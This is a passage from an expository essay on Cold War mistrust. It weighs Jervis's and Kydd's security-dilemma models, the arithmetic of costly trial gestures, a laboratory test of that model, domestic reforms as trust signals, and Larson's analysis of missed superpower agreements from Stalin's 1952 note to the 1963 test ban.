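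But the same war also contained a spiral of fear. American leaders meant to destroy North Korea's forces and unite Korea. When their troops advanced north of the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas, the Chinese leader Mao Zedong believed they would threaten China, and he sent in his own army.

Together, these cases suggest that Stalin was both greedy and insecure. He pressed where he expected little resistance, and most of what he took or tried to take also had some defensive use. Neither of Jervis's original models describes that combination.

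### Was Western mistrust justified?

Kydd's 2005 book comes close to the traditional view that Soviet expansion caused the Cold War and that the West was largely right to be suspicious. In his model of a spiral, neither state knows whether the other is expansionist or only seeks security, or how much the other trusts it. Kydd shows that two security seekers can end up in conflict even if both reason correctly from the information they have, without the psychological biases that Jervis stressed. He calls such a spiral tragic. In his model, however, tragic spirals are much rarer than spirals in which at least one state really is expansionist.

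Suppose a government faces 100 rivals, half of them expansionist and half security seekers, and judges four out of five of each correctly. It will distrust 40 expansionists and 10 security seekers, so its distrust is justified in 80 per cent of cases. If bias leads it to distrust 30 security seekers instead of 10, the figure falls to 57 per cent. Kydd's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how well governments read the evidence.

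In his account of 1945–50, the United States wanted security and began with some trust in its wartime ally, while the Soviet Union was suspicious from the start and probably expansionist. American trust then fell because evidence against Stalin accumulated.

Kydd's model gives this history only modest support. With suitable assumptions about beliefs and preferences, it can fit almost any sequence of events, so Kydd uses it as a guide to the evidence and does not claim that the history tests it. In the model, stronger states are also more likely to be expansionist. In 1945 the United States was much stronger than the Soviet Union and the only country with atomic bombs, so by this reasoning Stalin, too, had some grounds for mistrust.

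Revisionist historians, who blame the Cold War mainly on American policy, argue that Moscow could have had good relations with Washington only by accepting American dominance. Anatoly Dobrynin, a long-serving Soviet ambassador to the United States, claimed that by the early 1950s Stalin saw American actions as preparations for an unprovoked all-out war. Jervis replies that this fear made Stalin more cautious, whereas in a full security dilemma it would have made him more belligerent. He also points out that Canadian and West European leaders seem to have shared Washington's alarm, which would be odd if American officials had invented it.

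Even if Stalin acted out of fear, a more conciliatory Western policy might not have changed his behavior. Jervis cites Vojtech Mastny's history of the period, *The Cold War and Soviet Insecurity*, for the possibility that a tougher Western policy would have produced a better outcome.

Archival historians have narrowed some of these disagreements. Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov, working from Soviet records, describe serious flaws in how Stalin and Molotov judged risk, which helps explain how Stalin, a cautious man, could approve the attack in Korea. Melvyn Leffler argues that a sense of vulnerability drove American policy and that officials responded to it reasonably. Marc Trachtenberg counters that Leffler understates both the Soviet threat and how strong American officials believed the Soviet Union to be. The dispute has lasted partly because scholars also disagree about how much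 safety a state can reasonably demand.

### Why Jervis found the security dilemma a poor fit

In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls reading Jervis's 2001 essay three or four times before he understood that it did not blame the Cold War on the security dilemma. He was stunned, and asked Jervis what would count as a security dilemma if the Cold War did not.

One of Jervis's reasons is that Stalin would have been hard to reassure. Stalin had spent his life treating rivals as mortal threats, and communist doctrine taught him that capitalist states were bound to be hostile. Jervis doubts that anything short of a complete American withdrawal from Western Europe and neutral, compliant governments in much of the continent would have made him feel safe. Stalin also needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home, so a calmer world would have threatened his hold on power.

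Another argument against the spiral explanation is that Soviet leaders did not want to preserve the world as it was. They expected communism to spread and believed they had a duty to help it spread. Jervis adds that they would not risk what they already held. But the security dilemma assumes that both sides would accept the status quo if they could be sure of keeping it, and the Soviet side would not have.

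American leaders would gladly have preserved the status quo of 1945, but they did not believe it would last. A 1952 State Department planning paper said that "one side will gain and the other will decline". They therefore tried to reduce Soviet influence, including through covert action. Their motives were defensive, but to Moscow the results looked like expansion.

Jervis calls this a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides might give up the chance to expand in exchange for safety, but technology, events beyond their control, fear of the other's growing power or their own demanding ideas of safety prevent such a bargain. More trust would not remove these obstacles, so there are no missed opportunities for radically better relations in a deep dilemma. Booth and Wheeler question whether it is really a security dilemma at all. They have a point, because if each side can be safe only when the other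 is not, the two have a real conflict of interest that better mutual understanding will not end.

Jervis is more confident about the conflict as a whole than about particular moments in it. He concedes that even complete records might not show how Soviet leaders would have responded to a different American policy.

### When mistrust is not an error

A theory that treats mistrust as an error has to show that the mistrust was mistaken. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) distinguishes whether a belief was true from whether leaders had good reasons for it. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm to overturn the European order. He was right, but it is not clear that he had more evidence or reasoned better than the officials who disagreed. Leaders can also have good reasons for a belief that is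 false. If American officials had put the chance that Stalin was expansionist at 90 per cent, proof that he was not would not show that they had misjudged the odds.

If Western leaders were right to distrust Stalin, there was no mistaken distrust for Kydd's theory to correct, since trust should be low when a rival really would exploit it. Larson's psychological explanation would also account for less, because leaders who doubted Stalin's good faith were not distorting the evidence. Even a Western leader who understood Stalin's fears perfectly would have faced a man who needed enemies, and reassurance in 1946 might have brought more Soviet demands on Iran and Turkey.

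Mistrust can still be right in general and wrong on a particular point. In the case of Korea, for example, Western leaders overestimated the risks that Stalin would take. Mao's fear of American troops was a separate matter, and a more cautious advance by those troops might have kept China out of the war. Mistrust can also outlast the reasons for it. After Stalin died, Western governments had to decide how much of what they had learned about him applied to his successors.

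## How can a state learn whether its rival is trustworthy?

Western governments could have judged Stalin's successors by testing them. In Kydd's theory, a state gives its rival a limited opportunity to cheat and sees whether the rival takes it. His model shows how large the opportunity should be and what goes wrong if it is too large or too small.

### The choice without a trial

States A and B from the earlier example have agreed to limit their missile launchers. Each can cooperate by keeping to the limit or defect by secretly breaking it, and must choose before it knows what the other has done. Each knows its own type but not the other's. The table gives A's payoffs, numbers that represent how much A values each outcome. They come from *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), in which the political scientists Yoder and Haynes restate Kydd's model and test it in a laboratory.

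| Outcome | A is a security seeker | A is expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| A cooperates, B defects | −1 | −1 |

The two types differ only in the top two rows, and both lose 1 if B exploits them.

If A is expansionist, it defects whatever it expects B to do, because defecting gets it 2 rather than 1 if B cooperates and 0 rather than −1 if B defects.

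If A is a security seeker, its choice depends on its trust, *t*, which is the probability it assigns to B also being a security seeker. Suppose B cooperates if it is a security seeker and defects if it is an expansionist. If A cooperates, it gets 2 with probability *t* and −1 with probability 1 − *t*, for an average of 3*t* − 1. If A defects, it gets 1 with probability *t* and 0 otherwise, for an average of *t*. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3*t* − 1 ≥ *t*, which means A's trust must be at least one half.

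Suppose that A and B are both security seekers, but each puts the chance that the other is one at 40 per cent. Each expects a payoff of 0.2 from cooperating and 0.4 from defecting, so both reasonably defect and get 0, though each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. They would still both defect if only A were trusting, because A should defect if it knows that B is too suspicious to cooperate.

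The threshold of one half depends on these payoffs. If A would lose 4 instead of 1 when B cheats, A would need trust of 80 per cent. If early warning cut the loss to 0.5, A would need trust of only one third.

### Adding a trial round

In Kydd's full model the two states play a trial round and then a main round. The main round has the payoffs in the table, and the trial has the same payoffs multiplied by α (alpha), the size of the trial. If α is 0.2, a security seeker gets 0.4 when both states cooperate in the trial and loses 0.2 if it cooperates and its rival cheats. Each state sees what the other did in the trial before it chooses in the main round.

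The trial reveals a state's type only if security seekers cooperate in it and expansionists defect. If each state expects this, it will treat any rival that defects in the trial as an expansionist.

An expansionist A might pose as a security seeker by cooperating in the trial. This lowers its trial payoff by α whatever B does, from 2α to α if B cooperates and from 0 to −α if B defects. But B is a security seeker with probability *t*, and if it is, the pose will persuade it to cooperate in the main round, where A can exploit it and get 2. The pose therefore gains A an average of 2*t* in the main round, so A will defect in the trial, and reveal itself, if α is at least 2*t*.

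The calculation is different if A is a security seeker. If B is also a security seeker, cooperating in the trial gains A α more than defecting would, and leads to a further gain of 2 in the main round. If B is expansionist, A loses α. Cooperating is worth the risk when *t*(α + 2) ≥ (1 − *t*)α. If trust, *t*, is below one half, α can be at most 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

The trial therefore separates the types when α lies between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). The table shows this range for several levels of trust. The last column shows how many launchers a trial agreement would have to cover if the main treaty covered 1,000 launchers of equal importance.

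| Trust (*t*) | Lowest α | Highest α | Launchers in the trial agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 | 667 to 2,000 |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | 1 | 500 to 1,000 |
| 1/10 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 200 to 250 |
| 1/100 | 0.02 | 0.0204 | 20 to 20.4 |

The upper limit is always above the lower one, but the range between them can become very narrow. When trust is 1 per cent, 20 is the only whole number of launchers within the range, and at 20 an expansionist would be indifferent between posing and cheating.

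In a passage of his 2005 book that Yoder and Haynes quote, Kydd concludes that security seekers can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". If they are very mistrustful, they need only start with smaller steps. In *Overcoming Mistrust*, Kydd (2000) finds that small opening gestures can also overcome mistrust among many players. In a related version of the model, trust can arise between players who care only about themselves but deal with each other repeatedly.

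The same arithmetic shows why promises fail. A promise puts nothing at risk, so it is a trial with α equal to zero, which is below 2*t* whenever there is any trust to exploit. Avidit Acharya and Kristopher Ramsay claim that their 2013 model supports the pessimists. Yoder and Haynes point out that the states in this model can communicate only through statements that put nothing at risk, so it does not test Kydd's argument about risky actions.

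### What happens when the trial is the wrong size

A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. When α falls within the range, the result is a separating equilibrium, in which the two types act differently, so each state learns the other's type from the trial. Two security seekers then cooperate in the main round, and a security seeker that has met an expansionist has lost only α.

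If the trial is too large for the level of trust, security seekers will not risk cooperating, and everyone defects in both rounds. In this pooling equilibrium, peaceful and aggressive states act alike, so neither side learns anything about the other.

If instead trust is below one half and the trial is too small to deter expansionists from posing as security seekers, they still cannot all pose in equilibrium. If they did, security seekers would learn nothing from cooperation in the trial and would remain too suspicious to cooperate in the main round, so posing would gain nothing. If none posed, security seekers would trust every state that cooperated in the trial, and an expansionist would gain by posing. The result is a mixed equilibrium, in which states choose partly at random.

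For example, suppose trust is one third and α is 0.6, just below the lower limit of 0.67. With these payoffs, expansionists cooperate in the trial 40 per cent of the time. A security seeker that sees its rival cooperate raises its trust from 33 to 56 per cent, and then cooperates in the main round 90 per cent of the time. The trial gives it some information, but an expansionist still has a fair chance of deceiving it.

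When trust is at least one half and the trial is small, every state cooperates in the trial. Security seekers then cooperate in the main round, as they were already trusting enough to do, and expansionists exploit them. A government in this position learns nothing from its rival's cooperation in the trial, because an expansionist would also have cooperated. It would need a larger trial to learn anything about its rival.

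Defecting in both rounds is also an equilibrium at every level of trust. If A is certain that B will defect whatever happens, A can do no better than defect too. Kydd sets this equilibrium aside, reasoning that states with enough trust would not settle on an outcome when both prefer another that is available. That is reasonable for states with some trust in each other, but less obvious for two enemies who have expected the worst of each other for thirty years.

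### Too cheap to inform, too dangerous to send

Offensive realists doubt that a state can often find a gesture of the right size, a difficulty critics call the Goldilocks problem. Any gesture that would hurt an expansionist, such as scrapping tanks, also leaves a security seeker more exposed. If the rival is dangerous, the security seeker will not take the risk. If the gesture is safe, an expansionist can make it too.

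Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, examines whether a state can use its military forces to show a rival that it is peaceful. Defensive realists, who are more optimistic about this, had argued that reassurance is easiest when defensive weapons are distinguishable from offensive ones and defence has the advantage. A peaceful state could then buy fortifications instead of bombers, and its rival would see the difference. Montgomery replies that when defence has the advantage, every state has reason to buy defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little. A security seeker would have to make much larger concessions to stand out, and these might endanger it. He finds conditions favourable only when offence and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. He illustrates the argument with the Anglo-German naval race before 1914, Khrushchev's troop cuts and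 Gorbachev's arms policies.

Rosato has broader doubts about whether states can read each other's intentions. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato 2026) has since drawn a stronger conclusion, arguing that great powers are always in a security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to protect themselves.

Kydd's model is a good answer to the claim that no suitable gesture can exist, but the narrow range of suitable sizes supports the sceptics. Suppose A's advisers put trust at 10 per cent and design a trial with α of 0.22. If the true figure is 13 per cent, the lower limit for α is 0.26, so the trial is too small and some expansionists will pass it. No government can measure trust to within three percentage points, and nobody can say with much confidence that one treaty is worth 22 per cent of another.

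Whether any size of trial can separate the two types at very low trust also depends on the payoffs. Suppose an expansionist expects to be stronger by the main round, so that exploiting B then would be worth 3 to it instead of 2. Posing as a security seeker in the trial would now gain it 3*t*, so the lower limit rises to 3*t*, while a security seeker's upper limit stays the same. At trust of 10 per cent, a trial would have to be larger than 0.3 to expose an expansionist but no larger than 0.25 for a security seeker to risk it. No trial can meet both conditions at this or any other level of trust below one sixth.

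This is consistent with Kydd's central result, which requires security seekers to be more willing than expansionists to take risks. In the example, the expansionist is more willing because it has more to gain from being believed. Yoder and Haynes accept that shifting power creates an extra barrier to reassurance, though in later models, including some of their own, reassurance is still possible in theory. But a rising power's gestures may be the hardest to interpret, because it has the most reason to wait.

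### A laboratory test

Even if a gesture of the right size exists, real people may not recognise it or may be too frightened to make it. To test this, Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play the game for money at Purdue University, collecting 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each game, a computer paired the players at random and assigned each a type. Players knew their own type but only the probability that their partner was a security seeker, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The size of the trial, α, was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2.

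In the main round, a security seeker earned $1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting its partner, 33 cents if both defected and nothing if its partner exploited it. An expansionist earned $1 for exploiting its partner and 67 cents if both cooperated, with the other payoffs unchanged. Between the rounds, players saw what their partner had done, guessed its type and said how sure they were, earning 50 cents for a correct guess.

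The researchers deliberately made the test easy for the theory. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and trial size, the model predicted that every pair of security seekers would cooperate in the main round. If it failed under these conditions, there would be little reason to expect it to work between governments. Another reason for making the test easy was that players in preliminary sessions at the lowest level of trust had cooperated much less than the model predicted, so the researchers added the two higher levels.

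Players responded to the size of the trial much as Kydd's theory predicts. Security seekers cooperated at a fairly steady rate in trials of up to 0.6 and less often in larger ones. Expansionists cooperated much less often once the size rose from 0.2 to 0.4. Security seekers made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves in the smallest trials but nearly 85 per cent in the largest. Players also treated cooperation as stronger evidence of trustworthiness when it was riskier. Pairs of security seekers were therefore most likely to cooperate in the main round after trials of intermediate size.

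Pairs of security seekers still failed to cooperate far more often than the model predicts. With all levels of trust combined, their best result was just over 40 per cent cooperation in the main round, after trials of 0.6. At the highest level of trust, their best result was 54 per cent. At the lowest level, they failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time when α was between 0.4 and 1. The model predicts that they would cooperate every time when α was 0.8 or 1.

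Much of the shortfall seems to have come from excessive pessimism. Yoder and Haynes used the other players' actual behaviour to work out when a security seeker would have gained from cooperating in the trial. Security seekers defected 43.4 per cent of the time in those conditions. At high trust and an α of 0.6, for example, a player could expect 91 cents from cooperating and 65 cents from defecting.

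The defectors also raised their trust less when a partner cooperated, by 0.189 on average compared with 0.254 among players who had cooperated themselves. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people tend to assume the worst, but that the dangers of international life do not force everyone to do so. They cite an earlier experiment by Joshua Kertzer and Kathleen McGraw, which also found worst-case thinking to be a personal trait. If that is right, offensive realism is partly right about how some leaders will act, but wrong that rational states must act that way.

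Students playing for cents may not be a good guide to how governments behave. The researchers argue that many of their subjects were economics majors at a strong programme, who should have understood the game well, but they acknowledge that experienced policymakers might come closer to the model's predictions. Governments have diplomats, intelligence services and years of dealing with the same rival, all of which the students lacked. Their leaders also answer to legislatures and generals, who may punish them more heavily for trusting too much than for trusting too little.

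The experiment did not test the deep mistrust found between real enemies. Its lowest level of trust was one third, where the range of suitable trial sizes is wide. At 10 per cent, only one of the six trial sizes would have fallen within the range, exactly at its lower limit. Yoder and Haynes present the poor results at low trust as evidence against Kydd's claim that initial mistrust does not matter. They also acknowledge that his range shrinks as trust falls, which would make failure more common among players who make mistakes. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the practical optimism that readers might draw from the model than against its logic. Testing the logic at low trust would require much smaller trials, with smaller differences between their sizes.

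### Domestic reforms as signals

A security seeker hesitates to cut its weapons because the value of the cut depends on what its rival does next. Many domestic policy decisions do not have this drawback. *The Domestic Sources of International Trust*, by the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her co-authors, adds such decisions to a game much like Kydd's. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, they argue that domestic policy is often more useful than arms reductions for building trust between rivals.

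The new element is payoff independence, the extent to which a state's gains and losses from a decision are the same whatever its rival does. A government that reforms its welfare system experiences nearly all the gains and losses regardless of how other states react. Allowing a free press has less payoff independence, because a rival might use the newspapers to spread propaganda. Cutting arms has little payoff independence. McManus and her co-authors claim only that domestic choices usually have more of it than foreign ones, not that every domestic choice has more than every foreign one.

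A domestic reform is evidence about a government's foreign policy only if governments that want peace abroad are also more likely to want the reform. The reform can be liberal or illiberal. During the Cold War, for instance, American officials took a foreign government's repression of communists as a sign that it would side with the United States.

Independence changes the payoffs in Kydd's game. Suppose the trial is a domestic reform, and half of its payoff depends only on the state's own preferences. A security seeker values the reform at 2 and the lack of it at 1. If it reforms and its rival exploits this, it gets half of 2 and half of −1, or 0.5. If it does not reform and its rival is hostile, it gets half of 1 and half of 0, also 0.5. If more than half of the payoff is independent, a security seeker prefers to reform even if it is certain that its rival is hostile.

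The upper limit on the trial then disappears, but the lower limit remains because an expansionist still gives up α by adopting a reform it dislikes. At trust of 10 per cent, an arms agreement would have to be 0.2 to 0.25 times the size of the main treaty, but a sufficiently independent reform could be any size from 0.2 upwards. Even if only a quarter of the payoff is independent for both sides, the upper limit rises from 0.25 to 0.57. Deeply suspicious rivals could therefore begin with sweeping changes at home, as McManus and her co-authors argue the Soviet Union did under Gorbachev, and move on to arms control once trust had risen.

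Their model also has a minimum level of trust, below which foreign policy signals cannot build more. Kydd says that no minimum is needed, and most of the difference comes from the size of the trial. In their basic version, the trial and the main round are equally important, so α is fixed at 1. With the payoffs used above, a security seeker will risk a trial of that size only if its trust is at least one quarter. Kydd lets the states shrink the trial to suit their level of trust, which removes the minimum.

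The rest of the difference between the two results comes from the payoffs. McManus and her co-authors illustrate their model with an expansionist that values exploitation 1.5 times as much as a security seeker values mutual cooperation. With these figures, no trial of any size would separate the two types if trust were below about 17 per cent, for the same reason that a rising power can be hard to test. The results are compatible, and the practical disagreement is over whether governments can accurately reduce the size of a gesture. McManus and her co-authors side with the sceptics, because armed forces change all the time and a rival may not notice that a few missiles have gone, let alone judge how much they mattered.

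They also find an equilibrium in which only one side takes a risk. A state that makes its own choices reforms first, knowing that its suspicious partner will not yet reciprocate. The partner cooperates in the main round if it sees the reform. For example, Washington waited after Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in a coup in May 1961. Park had once had communist ties, and American intelligence analysts could not rule out that he was a long-term communist agent. His government then cracked down on communists and began to modernise the economy. By October, the American ambassador was reporting that the new government offered much hope, and Kennedy's administration received Park at the White House late that year.

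The case shows how a domestic policy can change a foreign government's mind. But South Korea depended on the United States for its defence, and Washington wanted to know which side Park was on. To fit the case, McManus and her co-authors define a security seeker as a government that shares America's opposition to communism. Opposing the same enemy is different from passing up a chance to exploit a rival, so the case is weak evidence about how adversaries come to trust each other.

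The link between reform at home and restraint abroad is the weakest part of the theory. An expansionist government might liberalize its economy to pay for better weapons. Such a reform would require no sacrifice, so a rival could learn nothing from it. McManus and her co-authors concede that the link is imperfect and varies with circumstances. They find that a reform can build some trust if the correlation is moderate, though the rival would learn more if it were stronger. Rosato would not rely on the link at all.

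A state can also mistake a peaceful rival for a dangerous one. An authoritarian government may want peace with its neighbours but have no wish to free its press, and its rival might conclude from the lack of reform that it is dangerous. Some peaceful governments also have few reforms left to make. A country that already has free markets and open elections cannot introduce them to reassure anyone, and may have to rely on arms cuts instead, despite their risks.

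## Did mistrust make the superpowers miss agreements both wanted?

In Kydd's model, two security seekers can fail to cooperate because neither has seen enough evidence of the other's good faith. Larson argues that American and Soviet leaders often had such evidence and misread it.

### Larson's argument

Larson counts an opportunity as missed only if both sides "preferred or would have preferred" some agreement to none. Suppose state A would accept any limit between 800 and 1,200 missile launchers, and state B any limit between 1,000 and 1,500. Both would prefer a limit of 1,100 to an arms race. If A rejects that limit because it suspects a trick, the two have missed an opportunity. But if B would accept nothing below 1,300, no limit would be acceptable to both, and more trust would not produce a treaty.

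"Would have preferred" covers the case in which A's ministers reject 1,100 because they wrongly expect B to cheat, but would have wanted the treaty if they had judged B correctly.

Larson contrasts this argument with two kinds of realism. "Hard-core" realists think states compete because their interests conflict, while "soft-core" realists blame uncertainty and think states can cooperate as long as each reciprocates. Larson accepts that a prudent government should ask what its rival would gain by keeping an agreement and how well that rival has kept earlier ones, but she argues that leaders often judge motives in less reliable ways.

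In *Anatomy of Mistrust*, Larson (1997) examines five turning points: the two years after Stalin's death in 1953, Khrushchev's peace offensive from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 to the U-2 affair in 1960, the Kennedy administration, the détente of Nixon and Brezhnev, and the Gorbachev period. She concludes that American leaders often refused Soviet offers to negotiate because they feared a trap.

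### How leaders misread a rival

People tend to attribute an enemy's hostile acts to its character and its friendly acts to its circumstances. If country B shoots down one of country A's aircraft, A's ministers call B aggressive, but if B cuts its army, they say it has run out of money.

The effect builds up over time. Suppose A's ministers think there is a one-third chance that B is a security seeker. B makes a gesture that a security seeker would be twice as likely to make as an expansionist, so they should raise their estimate to one half. If B then does something hostile that an expansionist would be twice as likely to do, they should lower it back to one third. But ministers who attribute the gesture to B's lack of money leave their estimate at one third, then lower it to one fifth after the hostile act. After three such rounds, an even-handed observer's estimate would still be one third,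 while the ministers' would be about 6 per cent.

The political scientist Ole Holsti found this habit in John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who tended to attribute milder Soviet behaviour to Soviet weakness or failure. Larson cites Holsti's study in an earlier article, *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty* (1987). Dulles could have been right on any one occasion, since governments do sometimes make peace because they are short of money, but it is a mistake to look for such explanations only when the rival is friendly.

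Suspicious leaders may also distrust a large concession more than a small one, because they assume an enemy would not give something away unless it expected to gain more.

A third habit, which psychologists call reactive devaluation, is valuing an offer less because an opponent made it. The Decision Lab's *Why is negotiation so difficult?* describes an experiment in which people read a peace plan for Israel and the Palestinians. Pro-Israeli readers took "limited militarization" of the Occupied Territories to mean something like a city police force if they thought Israelis had written the plan, but something closer to a national army if they thought Palestinians had. Neutral readers showed no such difference.

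A can reasonably value a treaty somewhat less because B wrote it, since B knows more than A about B's secret factories and may have drafted the treaty around them. A makes an error when it discounts the treaty by more than B's plausible secrets would justify. Governments also have lawyers who can clarify a phrase like "limited militarization", while the people in the experiment did not.

### Stalin's note on Germany, 1952

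A Soviet offer made a year before the first of Larson's turning points shows how hard it can be to tell a trap from an opportunity. In the early 1950s, the United States, Britain and France planned to rearm West Germany within a European Defence Community, a joint West European army. On 10 March 1952, the Soviet Foreign Ministry sent them its *Soviet Draft of a German Peace Treaty* (1952). The draft proposed reuniting Germany, withdrawing foreign troops within a year, and allowing the new state an army for its own defence. But Germany could not join an alliance against any country it had fought in the war.

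The Western governments replied that free elections throughout Germany must come first, and that the elected government must be free to join a defensive European community. Moscow agreed to discuss elections but refused to compromise on alliances, and the correspondence ended that autumn without a conference. Western officials were also thinking about German voters. In telegrams published by German History in Documents and Images, an online archive, American officials advised against discussing the treaty terms in detail and reported that Germans tended to treat the note as a serious offer.

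Historians who have studied Soviet documents disagree about whether Stalin was sincere. Roberts's *A Chance for Peace?* (2008) uses the Soviet foreign ministry's archives to study 1953 to 1955. Roberts finds the evidence on the note ambiguous and suggests that Stalin may not have been clear about what he wanted, but he thinks Molotov and his officials took the proposal seriously. Peter Ruggenthaler, who studied the files of the Soviet leadership, reaches a firmer conclusion in *Wielki blef Stalina* (2009; Polish for "Stalin's great bluff"). He argues that Stalin was only trying to stop West German rearmament, and that throughout the exchange Moscow was not ready to accept neutrality even for Austria.

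The Austrian evidence is telling because Stalin would have given up much less by accepting a neutral Austria than a neutral Germany. Most historians now agree with the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that Stalin meant to blame the West for dividing Germany, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *A missed chance for reunification?*. But the files can only show what Soviet officials planned, and nobody knows what Stalin would have done if the West had accepted his offer. Western governments could have found out more by calling a conference, though long talks might have delayed rearmament, as Stalin wanted.

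### The two years after Stalin's death

Stalin died on 5 March 1953. Georgy Malenkov, the new head of government, soon announced that the Soviet Union could settle all its disputes by agreement, even those with the United States. Within months Moscow had restored relations with Israel, dropped its demands on Turkey and accepted a truce in Korea. A British Foreign Office (1953) memorandum of 9 April listed changes inside the Soviet Union, including a large amnesty and the release of doctors whom the secret police had arrested under Stalin. The memorandum said the new leaders might go to considerable lengths to "give the impression" of protecting their citizens' liberty, which left open whether they meant it.

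American officials saw Stalin's death as a chance to weaken the Soviet government as well as a chance for peace. By 10 March the State Department was commenting on a draft plan for the "psychological exploitation" of his death. On 16 April, in a speech to American newspaper editors that became known as "The Chance for Peace", Eisenhower lamented what the arms race cost ordinary people and asked Moscow to prove its good intentions. Roberts summarises his demands as ending the Korean War, signing a treaty on Austria, releasing prisoners of war, negotiating seriously on disarmament and letting Eastern Europeans choose their own governments. Two days later Dulles told the same editors that Western strength had produced the change in Soviet conduct.

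*Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, replied with a long front-page article on 25 April. Molotov had corrected the draft, and the other Soviet leaders had reviewed it. The leadership rejected Eisenhower's criticisms but said it was ready to negotiate, and called for a German peace treaty and the withdrawal of occupation troops. On 11 May Churchill proposed a summit of the great powers, but Eisenhower wanted to see Soviet deeds first.

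Soviet leaders were discussing Germany more boldly in private. In a statement prepared on 2 June for East German leaders visiting Moscow, Malenkov said that Germany could reunite "only on the basis that Germany will be a bourgeois-democratic state". This is much better evidence of Soviet thinking than a diplomatic note, because he was not trying to impress the West.

The opening narrowed almost at once. On 17 June, protests in East Germany against higher work quotas became a national revolt, and Soviet troops put it down. Nine days later, Malenkov and his colleagues arrested Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. At a party meeting in July, Khrushchev accused Beria of wanting to hand 18 million Germans to the Americans. After that, any Soviet leader who argued for giving up East Germany risked the same accusation.

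Molotov nevertheless continued to propose a united, neutral Germany. At the Berlin conference in early 1954, he added a plan for a security treaty covering all of Europe. Western ministers suspected that he wanted to break up their alliance, and his draft instructions show that they were partly right. The first aim he listed was to exploit divisions among the Western powers to prevent West German rearmament. Roberts argues that Molotov also wanted a settlement, and a government can pursue both aims. In March 1954 Moscow offered to consider joining NATO, and the Western governments refused. The French parliament rejected the European Defence Community that August, but West Germany joined NATO instead in May 1955.

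**Austria.** The four wartime allies still occupied Austria, and Molotov had insisted in Berlin on keeping some troops in Austria until a German peace treaty was signed. In February 1955 he dropped that condition, provided there were guarantees against a new union of Austria with Germany. The Austrian chancellor, Julius Raab, went to Moscow in April and promised permanent neutrality. On 15 May the four powers signed the Austrian State Treaty, and Soviet troops left that autumn. Historians usually credit Khrushchev with overruling Molotov, but Roberts finds that Molotov's own ministry first proposed the change.

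Under the treaty, the Soviet Union gave up a military position that nobody was forcing it to leave. This was also one of the deeds Eisenhower had asked for. Dulles could still attribute it to circumstances, as a reward for Western firmness, and he had some grounds to, because Molotov gave way while the West was bringing West Germany into NATO.

On 10 May 1955, five days before the Austrian State Treaty was signed in Vienna, the Soviet Union proposed large cuts in armed forces, steps towards a ban on nuclear weapons, and an international agency to supervise both. It accepted troop ceilings that Western governments had suggested and agreed to inspectors at ports, railway junctions and airfields. The French negotiator, Jules Moch, said the proposal looked too good to be true. That September the American delegation put its own earlier proposals on hold.

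American officials lost interest in terms close to their own once Moscow accepted them, which looks like reactive devaluation. But they also had practical reasons. Inspectors could not reliably find hidden nuclear bombs, as the Soviets admitted in their proposal, and the United States relied on its nuclear weapons to offset a larger Soviet army. Some Western proposals may have been easy to make only because nobody expected Moscow to agree.

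### From Sputnik to the test ban

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Over the next three years Khrushchev mixed threats with conciliation. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. He toured the United States in September 1959, and in January 1960 he announced a cut of 1.2 million men in his armed forces. He said missiles had made many of the troops unnecessary, so American officials had reason to doubt that the cut showed goodwill.

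The most promising negotiation concerned nuclear tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 and began talks in Geneva. By spring 1960 they were close to a treaty banning all tests except small underground ones, which instruments could not reliably tell from earthquakes. The three countries would suspend those small tests voluntarily. They still disagreed about how long the suspension should last and how many inspections to allow each year. Their leaders were due to meet in Paris on 16 May.

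On 1 May a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane over the Urals. American officials claimed it was a weather aircraft that had strayed off course, and then Khrushchev announced that he had the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive. Eisenhower accepted responsibility. In Paris he said the flights had stopped, but he would not apologise, and Khrushchev left. The affair embarrassed Khrushchev at home, where he had told audiences that Eisenhower sincerely wanted peace.

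Eisenhower could easily have cancelled that U-2 flight. But we can't conclude that it prevented a test ban, because the two sides still disagreed about inspections and were far apart on Berlin. U-2 photographs had also helped calm American fears that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles, so the flights reduced mistrust in Washington while increasing it in Moscow.

The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. Kennedy's negotiators wanted eight to ten, and later seven. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy spoke warmly of the Soviet people and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The psychologist Charles Osgood, whom Larson also cites, had recommended small unilateral concessions like these to invite a reply. That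 August the three governments signed a treaty that banned every kind of test except underground ones, and so needed no inspectors on Soviet soil.

### How to test a missed opportunity

The claim that leaders missed an agreement is counterfactual, meaning that it is about what would have happened if something had been different. Larson's test, as Roberts quotes it, requires evidence that both sides wanted an agreement and that "history need not be completely rewritten" to get one. The test can be divided into three requirements.

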